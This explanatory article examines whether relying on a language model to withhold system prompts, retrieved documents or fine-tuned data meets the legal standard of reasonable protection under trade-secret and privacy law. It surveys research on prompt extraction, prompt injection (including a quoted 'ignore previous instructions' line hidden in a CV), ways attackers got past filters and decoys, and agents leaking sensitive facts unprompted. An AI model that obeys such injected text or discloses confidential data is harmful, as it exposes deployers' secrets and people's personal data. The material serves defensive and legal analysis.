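# Does putting confidential data behind a language model count as reasonable protection?

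## The legal tests and the places where a model holds confidential data

Companies now connect large language models to material they do not publish, such as internal files, customer records and the hidden instructions that steer the model, and let employees or the public question the models. Trade-secret law gives no remedy to an owner who took no reasonable steps to keep the secret, and privacy law requires anyone who holds personal data to secure it. Legislators wrote most of these rules before anyone used language models this way, and none of the rules settles whether a holder has done enough when the main thing keeping users from the data is the model's training to withhold it. The medical-AI company OpenEvidence brought the trade-secret lawsuits against competitors that came closest to a ruling on this question, but they had ended by October 2026 without one.

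Such a system usually involves two companies. The deployer connects the model to data and offers it to users, and the provider makes or hosts the model.

### One assistant and four places for a secret

A common deployment is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's own files. OpenAI sells one for ChatGPT. Its launch post, *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, describes the assistant preparing an employee for a client call by assembling a briefing from Slack messages, emails, notes from the last call and support tickets. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, members can retrieve only what they are already allowed to open in the connected source.

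A manufacturer that runs such an assistant and adds to it over time can end up with confidential data in the system prompt, a document store, the tools and databases the model can call, and the model's weights. The barriers between a user and the data differ in each place.

The system prompt contains the instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's first message. The manufacturer might use it to set the assistant's tone and the questions it should refuse, and perhaps to list discount limits or the procedure for escalating a safety complaint. Software joins this text to the user's question and feeds both to the model as one input. No access control (a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model) separates the two, because the model needs the instructions to follow them. The only safeguards against a user extracting the instructions are therefore the model's training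 not to reveal them, which works with varying success, and any filters the deployer has added. Steptoe, an American law firm, recommends filtering both questions and answers, limiting repeated near-identical queries, and keeping sensitive logic out of any component that users reach directly. The last recommendation nearly amounts to keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether.

In Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges compare a system prompt to source code because both determine how a program behaves and users normally see neither. But recovering source code from a compiled program takes a lot of work, whereas a model built to give full and helpful answers may output its prompt in reply to a question.

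Retrieval means fetching documents or records from a store and placing them in the model's input for it to use in its answer. Access control can provide most of the protection here, because software selects the documents before the model receives anything. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes two arrangements. In the simpler one, software fetches material from the source system when the user asks a question, under that user's own authorisation. In the other, software cuts files into passages ahead of time and puts them in a search index, along with copies of the source system's permission lists. When a user asks a question, the software checks those lists and returns only passages the user could have opened in the source system. It refreshes files and permissions every hour, so an employee who loses access to a folder may briefly keep getting answers from it. The index also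 inherits any mistake in the original permissions. If the manufacturer once shared its payroll folder with the whole company, the assistant will search that folder for any employee who asks.

Checking only one person's permissions is sometimes not enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee, Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. The assistant is allowed to read Alice's files, but Bob has hidden instructions in his email that make the draft carry material from those files back to him in coded form. This is prompt injection, meaning text typed by a user or planted in a document by an outsider that makes a model act against its deployer's instructions. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, warn that the attack can succeed even when people review both the email and the draft. They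 propose checking every document against the permissions of everyone in the exchange, so that nothing Bob isn't allowed to see enters the model's input.

Tools are functions that the model invokes by writing a request, such as a database query or an outgoing email, which separate software then carries out. What the user can reach depends on the account that software runs under. OpenAI's apps generally use each employee's own login and keep the credentials out of the model's input, so an injected instruction cannot extract them. Administrators can also limit what a tool will accept. An email tool can refuse every address outside the company's domain, whatever the model writes in the "to" field. But if the manufacturer connects its database through a single account with rights over every customer record, and adds no check on who is asking, only the model's behaviour prevents one customer's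 question from returning another customer's order. *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* (Vinti and Choy, 2026) also warns that several AI agents with overlapping permissions can together reach more than any single employee could.

Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, specialised set of documents. The manufacturer might fine-tune on old tenders and test reports so that new drafts follow its methods. The model does not store those documents as separate files, so file permissions cannot protect them there. A model can retain passages well enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. It can also reveal the substance of a restricted document by paraphrasing it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an employee outside human resources who questions a model that his firm has fine-tuned on its pay policies.

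The researchers doubt that filters or differential privacy can solve the problem. A filter that inspects an answer cannot tell whether the answer draws on a document the user is not allowed to open. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the result, still permits some leakage up to that limit. Its standard form also protects only single records, while the details of a pay policy or merger plan are spread across many related documents. The researchers argue that extending the guarantee to whole groups of documents degrades the model so much that it is hardly worth having.

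A firm can control who may use the model at all. If it fine-tunes a model on a set of documents, a user may use that model only if they have permission to read every document in the set. Choosing the training data then becomes a graph problem, with documents on one side, users on the other, and a line between a document and each user on its permission list. A safe model corresponds to a biclique, which is a group of documents and a group of users in which every user has a line to every document. Training on more documents generally means that fewer people may use the model. For example, if Alice and Charlie may both read the tenders and the test reports, but only Alice may read the payroll, the firm can train one model on the tenders and reports for both of them, or one on all three for Alice alone.

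Finding the biclique with the most lines is computationally hard in general. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data, uses a shortcut. It takes each existing permission list as a candidate group of users, collects the documents that everyone in the group may read, and then adds any other users who may read all of those documents.

The guarantee here follows from the definition and needs no experiment, but it is only as reliable as the permission lists. *Chain-of-Authorization*, a paper from March 2026, instead describes a method for training the model itself to work out whether a request is authorised before answering it. In tests, the method made models refuse unauthorised requests more often, including under automated attack, and kept accuracy on ordinary tasks high. Its protection still depends on how often the model behaves as trained, and Bhatt and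 colleagues reject that kind of protection as insufficient on its own.

### The definition of a trade secret

An owner in the United States can sue over a stolen trade secret under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The relevant terms are in section 1839 of title 18, the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). Under section 1839(3), nearly any financial, business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, however the owner stores it, on two conditions:

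- (A) the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret"; and
- (B) the information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it "through proper means".

To succeed in a claim, the owner must prove misappropriation as well as the existence of a secret. In the simplest case, misappropriation means that someone acquired the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came by improper means. Under section 1839(6), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage "through electronic or other means", and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. They do not include reverse engineering, independent derivation or "any other lawful means of acquisition".

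The idea of proper means thus appears on both sides of the case. Extraction means getting a model to output confidential material. If extraction by clever questioning is a proper means, then a system prompt that any user can extract in a few minutes is readily ascertainable and was never a trade secret. If it is an improper means, the ease of extraction does not by itself defeat condition (B), although a defendant can still cite it as evidence that the owner's measures were poor. The Weil lawyers in Chambers think courts could decide either way. A judge might call such questioning improper, especially where the terms of use forbid it, or might treat it as something like reverse engineering. This uncertainty hurts the owner first because, as Vinti and Choy point out, a trade secret is not presumed valid as a patent is, so the owner has to prove that the information qualifies.

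Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (1985), a model law, and owners often bring state and federal claims together. The Act's wording is close to the federal text, but it requires efforts "that are reasonable under the circumstances" to maintain secrecy. The drafters' official comment is more specific than either statute. It lists measures that courts have counted as reasonable efforts, such as telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to those who need to know, and controlling entry to the plant. Carelessness that makes the information public can end protection.

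Under the model law, an owner whose secret gets out by mistake can also have a claim against a person who later uses it with reason to know of the mistake, provided that the mistake was not itself a failure of reasonable efforts. A deployer could argue that this rule covers a model that leaked once under odd conditions, but that argument would be harder to make for a model that leaks whenever somebody asks.

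Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must also have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

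The directive is more explicit than the American statutes about what an outsider may do. Article 3 allows the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that its maker has made available to the public, and a person who questions a public chatbot could argue that she was testing such a product. The deployer would cite Article 4, which prohibits unauthorised access to electronic files and any other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. It could also cite recital 16, which treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The terms of use therefore carry some weight in Europe too, subject to any limits national law sets on such agreements.

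### Why secrecy need not be perfect

None of these texts defines how much protection is reasonable. American judges have mostly worked that out case by case, and Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago explained the reasoning at length in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991). Rockwell made printing presses and spare parts for them. Its "piece part drawings" recorded the materials, tolerances and methods of manufacture for each part. Two former Rockwell employees had gone to work for DEV, a competitor, one of them after a guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. When Rockwell sued, 100 of its drawings were found in DEV's possession.

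Rockwell took real precautions, but they were loose. It kept the drawings in a vault, admitted only authorised employees with identification, and made its 200 engineers sign confidentiality agreements and sign drawings out. But the engineers could make copies, and so could the outside machine shops that manufactured parts for Rockwell. The shops had agreed to return the drawings, but Rockwell did not enforce this, and even firms that had bid for a job and lost could keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault. The trial judge concluded that Rockwell had no trade secrets left and ended the case without a trial.

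Posner and his colleagues reversed. In his account, the owner's precautions matter partly as evidence. If a secret is hard to get honestly, a competitor who has it is more likely to have got it dishonestly, and an owner's spending on protection suggests that the information is valuable. But precautions also have costs, some of them indirect. If Rockwell had forbidden copying, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the outside shops could hardly have made the parts. "Perfect security is not optimum security," he wrote. The question was whether the additional benefit of a further precaution would have exceeded its cost, and he thought a judge could answer it without a trial "only in an extreme case". The decision left a jury to determine whether Rockwell had done enough.

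The same weighing would probably favour some protections for a language model over others. Removing every confidential file from the manufacturer's assistant would be very secure but would defeat the purpose of having the assistant, much as a ban on copying would have done at Rockwell. Checking existing permission lists before retrieval is far less burdensome, as is moving a discount formula out of the system prompt if the assistant can work without it. Posner's opinion would give little support to an owner who skipped these easier measures.

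*E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), from the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, is more generous to owners. DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. On 19 March 1969 two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over the site and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, and DuPont said a skilled person could work out the process from the photographs. The Christophers replied that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and deceived nobody, and that they owed DuPont no duty of confidence.

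The court still held that DuPont had a valid claim. Judge Irving Goldberg wrote that it is improper to take a process without permission, rather than discover it independently, unless the owner voluntarily disclosed it or failed to take reasonable precautions. DuPont would have had to go to enormous expense to put a temporary roof over its half-built plant and stop what he called "a school boy's trick". The law could require reasonable precautions against prying eyes, he wrote, but "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement". The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act later cited the case to support the point that courts do not require extreme and unduly expensive procedures.

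*Christopher* helps a deployer whose model has leaked, because it holds that conduct that breaks no other law can still be an improper means. It is less useful on the question of precautions. DuPont's plant was exposed only until the builders finished it, while a system prompt stays behind the same public text box for as long as the service runs. Goldberg excused owners from guarding against methods of espionage that they could not anticipate, detect or prevent, but he allowed that they might have to build "ordinary fences and roofs". Prompt injection is a familiar attack, so a deployer could not easily call it unanticipated. Its better argument would be that nothing available at a tolerable cost prevents it. The precedent is also isolated. According to an article from AIPLA, the American Intellectual Property Law Association, more than sixty courts have cited *Christopher*, but half a century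 later there was no other published case in which a defendant was liable without having broken a law, a contract or a confidence.

The Weil lawyers report that in more ordinary cases, courts have looked for confidentiality agreements, physical and digital security, need-to-know limits, rules on returning materials, staff training and labels on documents. They expect the list to grow for companies that offer models to the public, and suggest that judges may want to see tests against prompt injection, logs of what users asked, and a record of what the company did after a leak. Vinti and Choy recommend that companies define what their AI systems may retrieve, combine, store and transmit, and what employees may type into them. These forecasts and recommendations come from practising lawyers, and a court could require less.

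### Duties to secure personal data

For personal data in Europe, the main test is in Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Security of processing*. It binds both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Both must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to provide security that matches the risk. In judging what is appropriate, they may consider the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. This weighing resembles Posner's, except that the risk is to the people whom the data describe, so a company cannot discount it because its own losses would be small. The article mentions encryption, the ability to ensure "ongoing confidentiality", and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. It names unauthorised disclosure and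 unauthorised access among the dangers to assess, but does not mention language models.

The United States has no single equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, brings cases over poor security under its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that promises better security than it provides may also be deceiving its customers. Many states have their own statutes. California's, for example, requires businesses that hold certain kinds of personal information about its residents to maintain reasonable security procedures suited to the nature of that information. Further federal rules cover health and finance. What counts as reasonable under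 these laws again depends on circumstances, such as how sensitive the data are and what protections were available.

The vocabulary is close to that of trade-secret law, but the consequences of failure are different. Posner reasoned that if Rockwell had given its drawings to customers without asking them to keep the drawings confidential, DEV could have got them from the customers without doing anything wrong. Rockwell would have suffered the same harm as from a theft but would have had no remedy, because it had given up its right. The manufacturer in our example is in a similar position with the discount formula in its system prompt. No regulator will fine it under trade-secret law for leaving the formula there, but it may be unable to stop a competitor from using what the assistant disclosed.

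A company that holds personal data owes a duty to the people the data describes. They keep their rights after a leak, and under the GDPR they can claim compensation and the regulator can fine the company. The duty also applies before any leak, whereas a court normally examines a trade secret owner's reasonable measures only after the owner sues. Terms of use are much less useful for protecting personal data. A clause that forbids extraction lets a trade secret owner argue that the user broke a promise, but it does very little for an employee whose salary the assistant has disclosed to a colleague.

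One customer record can raise both problems. The price the manufacturer negotiated may be its trade secret, while the buyer's name and private telephone number are the buyer's personal data. If the assistant outputs that record to a stranger, the manufacturer may lose trade secret protection for the price and still have to answer to the buyer for disclosing the telephone number.

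## Experiments on whether a model can keep a secret

Researchers can measure how readily a model reveals confidential data by placing a known secret where the model can read it, letting people or programs try to extract it, and counting the successes. A deployer that relies on its model to withhold data will have to argue that the model is reliable enough, and these counts are the best evidence for or against that claim.

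### The 2024 capture-the-flag competition

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on machine-learning security, and describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams first built defences for a secret of six letters and digits, which the organisers' software wrote into the system prompt. Each team could use its own instructions in the prompt, a Python program that changed or blocked the model's answers, and a second filter in which a language model edited them. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, both long outdated. Because a model could protect any secret by refusing every request, the organisers also tested each defence on ordinary questions and rejected those that spoiled the answers.

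Teams then attacked one another's defences. In a practice stage, they could question a defence as often as they liked while it protected a random secret. In the scored stage, the secret stayed fixed, and each team had ten guesses at it and lost points for every new conversation.

Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44. Sixty-five teams attacked them in 137,063 conversations. They extracted the secret in only 5,461 of these (4%), and 30 teams never extracted one. But attackers broke every defence at least once. For a trade secret, that last result matters most, because a single competitor who extracts the manufacturer's discount formula can keep using it.

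The three best defences all put decoy secrets in the prompt and used Python filters to delete the real secret and its obvious variants from the model's output. Attackers got past the decoys by collecting secrets until the real one turned up. They got past the filters by having the model output the secret in an altered form that the filter did not recognise, or as a by-product of another task. Patience also helped, as 15% of the successful conversations contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the failed ones. Some teams used the filters to check their guesses, because a defended model could respond differently when its answer contained the real secret.

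The defenders had an easier task than a real company would, because they knew exactly which six characters to block. A company that wants to protect a procedure or a customer's complaint history has no fixed string to search for. But the attackers also had advantages, since they knew what the secret looked like and could practise without limit on a copy of the target. A company running a real service could log repeated attempts and cut the user off. The 4% is therefore not an estimate for any product in use today. The competition does show that people with strong incentives to build a good defence out of instructions and filters could not build one that withstood the attacks.

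### Hidden instructions in commercial products

Two years later, most commercial applications still leaked their system prompts when tested. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and agent-building services from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They took their extraction queries from open-source security communities and ran each one ten times. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of the ten runs returned consistent text and two researchers independently judged it to be the prompt. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst.

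Every leaked prompt revealed the application's working logic in enough detail for someone to copy it. About 5% also contained material from private documents, and 1.6% contained credentials. The developer of one popular travel planner had put a mapping service's access key in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service with that key.

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to disclose the prompt, so such an instruction often fails. Yang and colleagues do not say how common the instruction was among the applications that did not leak, so their data don't show how much it helps.

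In a controlled test reported in *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models known system prompts, had an automated agent try to recover them, and scored how closely the recovered text matched the original in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.72 with no defence, 0.68 with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt (a 6% reduction), and 0.59 with a much longer instruction that described the known classes of attack and how to respond to each (an 18% reduction). Claude Opus 4.5 protected its prompts slightly less well with the plain instruction than with none. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because any two system prompts resemble each other to some extent, but they are still useful for comparing defences.

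The same researchers report extracting the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they tried in January 2026. Most of those prompts are not public, so the researchers counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts agreed with one another, which is weaker evidence than a match with the actual prompt. By their own grading, only 2% of the results were verbatim and 29% were detailed paraphrases. The other 68% amounted to the model's identity and some generic guidelines, which a model might well produce without revealing anything confidential. But a detailed paraphrase can still disclose a trade secret, because the law protects information whatever its wording, so an assistant that explains the discount formula in its own words has disclosed it.

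Yang and colleagues looked inside three small open models to find out why an explicit instruction does so little. When a model produces a word, it gives each piece of its input a raw relevance score, then converts the scores into shares of attention using a function called softmax. Each share is proportional to e raised to the piece's score, so a lead of 1 in the raw score becomes a share about 2.7 times as large. The words of an extraction query tended to score slightly higher than the words of the defensive instruction, and softmax widened the gap. In successful attacks, the model already gave little attention to the instruction when it produced the first word of its answer. This is a correlation, but leakage fell sharply when the researchers trained a short sequence of numerical inputs to pull attention back to the instruction, which gives the explanation some support.

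Some defences greatly reduce leakage, but they can also make answers worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four defences that only reworded or added to the prompt left leakage between 5.6 and 7.1 on a ten-point scale, with answer quality above 7. Two methods that replace the readable prompt with learned numbers or changes to the model's internal state cut leakage to about 1.1, but lowered answer quality to 5.3 and 4.4. The paper's own method protected about as well as these two and scored over 33% better on usability on average. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a provider has but a deployer renting the model through an ordinary text interface usually does not.

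A line of text costs nothing but provides very little protection, so a company that relies on one to guard a valuable formula would have a weak case under *Rockwell*.

### Connected records and documents

Extracting text from a document store is a different task, because a stored passage reaches the model only if the retrieval software picks it. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each attack into two parts. One part varies the questions so that the software keeps fetching new passages, and the other induces the model to repeat what it has received. The researchers ran six published attacks on fourteen models, with 200 queries per attack, and found that the yield was close to the product of the two parts' success rates.

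In one test GPT-5.1 answered from a store of emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The most effective attack fetched 85.7% of the passages that 200 perfectly chosen queries could have fetched, and 99% of its queries got the model to repeat at least one. Multiplying the two gives 84.8%, and the measured yield was 83.2%. Against Gemini 3 Flash the same attack yielded 88.3%. (These are shares of the most that 200 queries could bring back, so a large store would still hold a great deal that the attacker had not seen.)

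That attack extracted only 6.8% from an older model, DeepSeek-V3, but another of the six attacks extracted 64.4% from the same model and emails. A deployer who had tested the model with only the first attack might have been satisfied. The GDPR's Article 32 mentions regular testing of security measures, but testing with one known attack would provide little evidence of security here.

Better models may make the problem worse. Across the models tested, those that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions tended to leak more often (a correlation of 0.58). The correlation is moderate and comes from a small sample. The likely reason for it is that a model that follows instructions well will also follow an attacker's instructions.

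When the researchers had a second model screen incoming questions for suspicious intent, no existing attack on DeepSeek-V3 yielded more than 2%. They then disguised the request for the documents as an ordinary reasoning task, and yields rose again to as much as 59.6%. Adding a filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text reduced the maximum to 30%. In 2024, the SaTML teams had also found that a filter stopped the attacks its designers anticipated but failed against people who adapted to it.

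An outsider can sometimes get confidential data from a model without an attack, just by asking for it. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested how business agents respond to such requests. The researchers, who worked at Salesforce, filled the company's customer-management software with synthetic records for two fictional firms, about 29,000 for one and 55,000 for the other. They then requested three kinds of information that the agents were supposed to refuse to give outsiders: another customer's private details, internal performance figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished pricing.

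With the normal system prompt, none of the nine models refused more than 2.1% of such requests when each came as a single question, and four never refused. A model that didn't refuse may still have failed to find the record, so these figures don't measure how often the models leaked data. The normal prompt contained no guidance on confidentiality, and the test shows that the models did not apply a confidentiality rule on their own, even where a new human employee would probably have hesitated.

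Adding the guidance increased refusals of confidential requests, but unevenly. The refusal rate rose to 62.9% for GPT-4o mini and to only 1.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models at ordinary customer questions, went from refusing 0.4% of confidential requests to refusing 24.2%, while its success on ordinary questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Some models did no worse on ordinary questions. The guidance generally had less effect in longer conversations.

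An assistant can also disclose too much when nobody has asked for anything improper. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built partly at Microsoft, tested agents on 125 routine office tasks that ended in a message to someone. The agents searched a simulated company's emails, chats and meeting notes, which contained both facts the recipient needed and facts the recipient should not learn, such as the sender's walk-away price in a negotiation. Across nine models, the share of cases in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive fact ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

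DeepSeek-R1, the safest model, passed on only 53% of the facts the recipient needed. Grok-3 had the worst disclosure rate and passed on 95%. GPT-5's disclosure rate was between theirs, at 27.8%, and it passed on 93%. More useful agents generally leaked more, though the correlation was only about 0.4. A language model did the grading and agreed with human graders 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

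Each of these experiments counts something different, so their rates don't form a single trend since 2024. Most of the 2026 extraction tests also used models released in 2025 or earlier, and the newest models may do better. But the results give no sign that ordinary model improvement has solved the problem. The best attack extracted most of what it could reach from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5 disclosed sensitive facts somewhat more often than the older GPT-4o (27.8% against 21.3%).

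Developers have made clearer progress against prompt injection in general, at least as measured by single attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of automatically generated direct attacks, which come from the user, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are planted in material the model reads. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

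A much larger test with human attackers gave similar single-attempt success rates for indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, participants had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. They succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The many kinds of harm included damaged code and missed deadlines, so these are not rates of data extraction. Participants could also see the agent's conversation before writing the attack, which few real attackers can do.

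### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

A failure rate of 1% or less sounds reassuring, but an attacker can usually try again. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that it stops *n* in a row is 0.99^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^n

which comes to about 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A script can send 500 questions in an afternoon. On the same assumption, a safeguard that failed only 0.05% of the time would have about a 39% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

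The formula assumes for convenience that attempts are independent, but they usually aren't. Attempts that rely on the same trick tend to fail together, so the fiftieth variation on a blocked idea adds less to the chance of success than the formula predicts. Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show the size of the error. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan tested the model with strong prompt injections and recorded how often at least one got through.

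| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

An average leak rate can also hide differences between deployments. Suppose half of all deployments can never leak and the other half leak on 2% of attempts. The average is still 1%, but after 500 attempts on each, about 50% of the deployments will have leaked, rather than the 99% expected if every deployment leaked at the average rate. A regulator would see fewer leaks across the market than expected, but a deployer in the weak half would almost certainly have lost its secret, and it may have no way to tell beforehand which half it is in.

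Such differences appear even within one model. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Failure rates also depend on the attacks used. Opus 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time in the public competition and 4.7% of the time in the test with strong attacks. A deployer that cites a provider's failure rate as proof of its own security needs to know which setting and which attacks produced that rate.

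The assumption is also wrong in ways that increase the deployer's risk. Attackers learn from failure, as the SaTML teams did when they worked out how each filter behaved. Once a method has worked, the next attempt with it has a better than 1% chance of success. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several model families, so a deployer may face a method developed on another company's product.

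Deployers can partly control *n* by limiting how many questions a user may ask and watching for runs of similar ones, as Steptoe recommends. This slows a lone attacker considerably, but it does less against someone with many accounts and doesn't help if the model discloses the record the first time a customer asks. Britain's cyber-security authority has warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

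### Keeping the record out of the session

Access control keeps records out of the model's input when the user isn't allowed to read them. If Charlie may not read the payroll, his session contains no payroll record for the model to repeat, whatever he types and however many times he tries. If the system relies on the model to refuse instead, the record is already in the input, and whether it stays secret depends on how the model responds to his wording.

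A deployer might give the model the permission rules and let it apply them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests this for models that turn plain-language questions into database queries. Adding a separate step to verify permissions made refusals more accurate, and fine-tuning helped models learn the rules. Still, the models that leaked less data outside a user's role tended to refuse legitimate requests. The paper concludes that learned behaviour needs structural checks alongside it.

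Access control can also fail. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, describes employees who accidentally change a document's tags, or who put personal details into a file without realising that software will later index it. *Permit* (2026) adds that a model may infer restricted information by combining material the user is allowed to see. If Charlie can read the staffing plan and the departmental budget, he may be able to estimate a colleague's salary without seeing the payroll. For most of these failures, an administrator can inspect a permission list, find the mistake and correct it, which closes that route. Nobody can inspect a model in the same way and confirm that no wording will extract the secret, and this difference matters for proving reasonable care. Inference from permitted files is an exception among the access-control failures, because there may be no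 incorrect permission to fix.

Checking only the asker's permissions does not solve the problem in CI-Work either, because the sender was entitled to every fact but the recipient was not. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone in the exchange. This would keep the sensitive facts out of the draft, as long as the permission lists recorded who should not see them.

These restrictions leave the assistant with less information. A salesperson who may open only her own accounts cannot ask what discount hospitals usually get across the company, even though the average might be harmless and a model with full access could have calculated it. A single contract can also contain a delivery date that everyone needs and a price that few should see. If permissions apply to the whole file, the assistant loses the date along with the price. Splitting the file or labeling its parts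 can fix this, but it takes work and creates new chances for error. Checking every participant's permissions limits the assistant further, since a reply to Bob can draw only on what Bob may read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers access control, encryption and other privacy methods, reports that such protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality.

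None of the experiments above compared the same assistant with and without individual permissions, so the loss from adding them is hard to quantify. But individual permissions definitely exclude some documents, which not every restriction on retrieval does. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) tested a filter that blocked any document that did not match the question closely enough. Even with a threshold strict enough to discard about half of the relevant documents, the extraction rate was still 24.6%. An attacker can get past such a filter by writing a question that matches the documents, but he cannot as easily change whose account he is using.

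A deployer can recover some of the lost usefulness with narrow tools. The manufacturer could let separate software calculate the average hospital discount and pass the model only the result, with a rule that blocks averages over very few customers. Similarly, a pricing tool could take the product and quantity and return a price, which would keep the discount formula out of the model's input, although a patient competitor might still learn something from the prices. The instructions about tone and refusals would have to stay in the system prompt, and the manufacturer should assume that some users will read them.

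## The British warning that prompt injection may never be fully fixed

Measured failure rates don't show whether a better model could one day eliminate the failures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber security, doubts that one could. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025. The NCSC keeps most of its staff's surnames private. He had noticed that many security professionals saw prompt injection as a new version of an old problem with a known fix.

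### Why a database can separate data from commands

The old problem is SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the manufacturer's website has a box for an order number, and the program behind it pastes whatever the customer types into the command "return the order whose number is ...". An attacker types `1042 OR 1=1`. The command now matches every order for which the number is 1042 or one equals one. The second condition is always true, so the database returns the whole table. The attack works because the database executes part of the attacker's input as a command instead of treating it all as data.

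Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the customer's text separately, so the text can only fill the gap. The database treats the attacker's entry as an order number that matches nothing. The developer doesn't have to foresee the attack, because no entry can change the command.

A language model's input has no such gap. The model receives instructions, retrieved documents and the user's question as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all of them. Providers mark which text came from whom and train models to give the deployer's instructions priority. But the marks are also tokens, and training gives the model only a tendency to prioritize text according to them.

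David C gives the example of a recruiter asking a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. A properly written database query would treat that line only as the contents of a field, but in a model's input it affects the prediction just as the recruiter's instruction does. Developers try to detect such lines, train models to rank instructions above data, and label the data more clearly. In David C's view, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. His account is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that an extraction query can draw more of a model's attention than the instruction meant to block it.

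He writes that there is "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection as they have SQL injection. He does not predict that attacks will always succeed, and because his argument concerns current models, it does not rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. Developers have already made attacks fail much more often, but they cannot guarantee, as a parameterised query does, that no wording will work.

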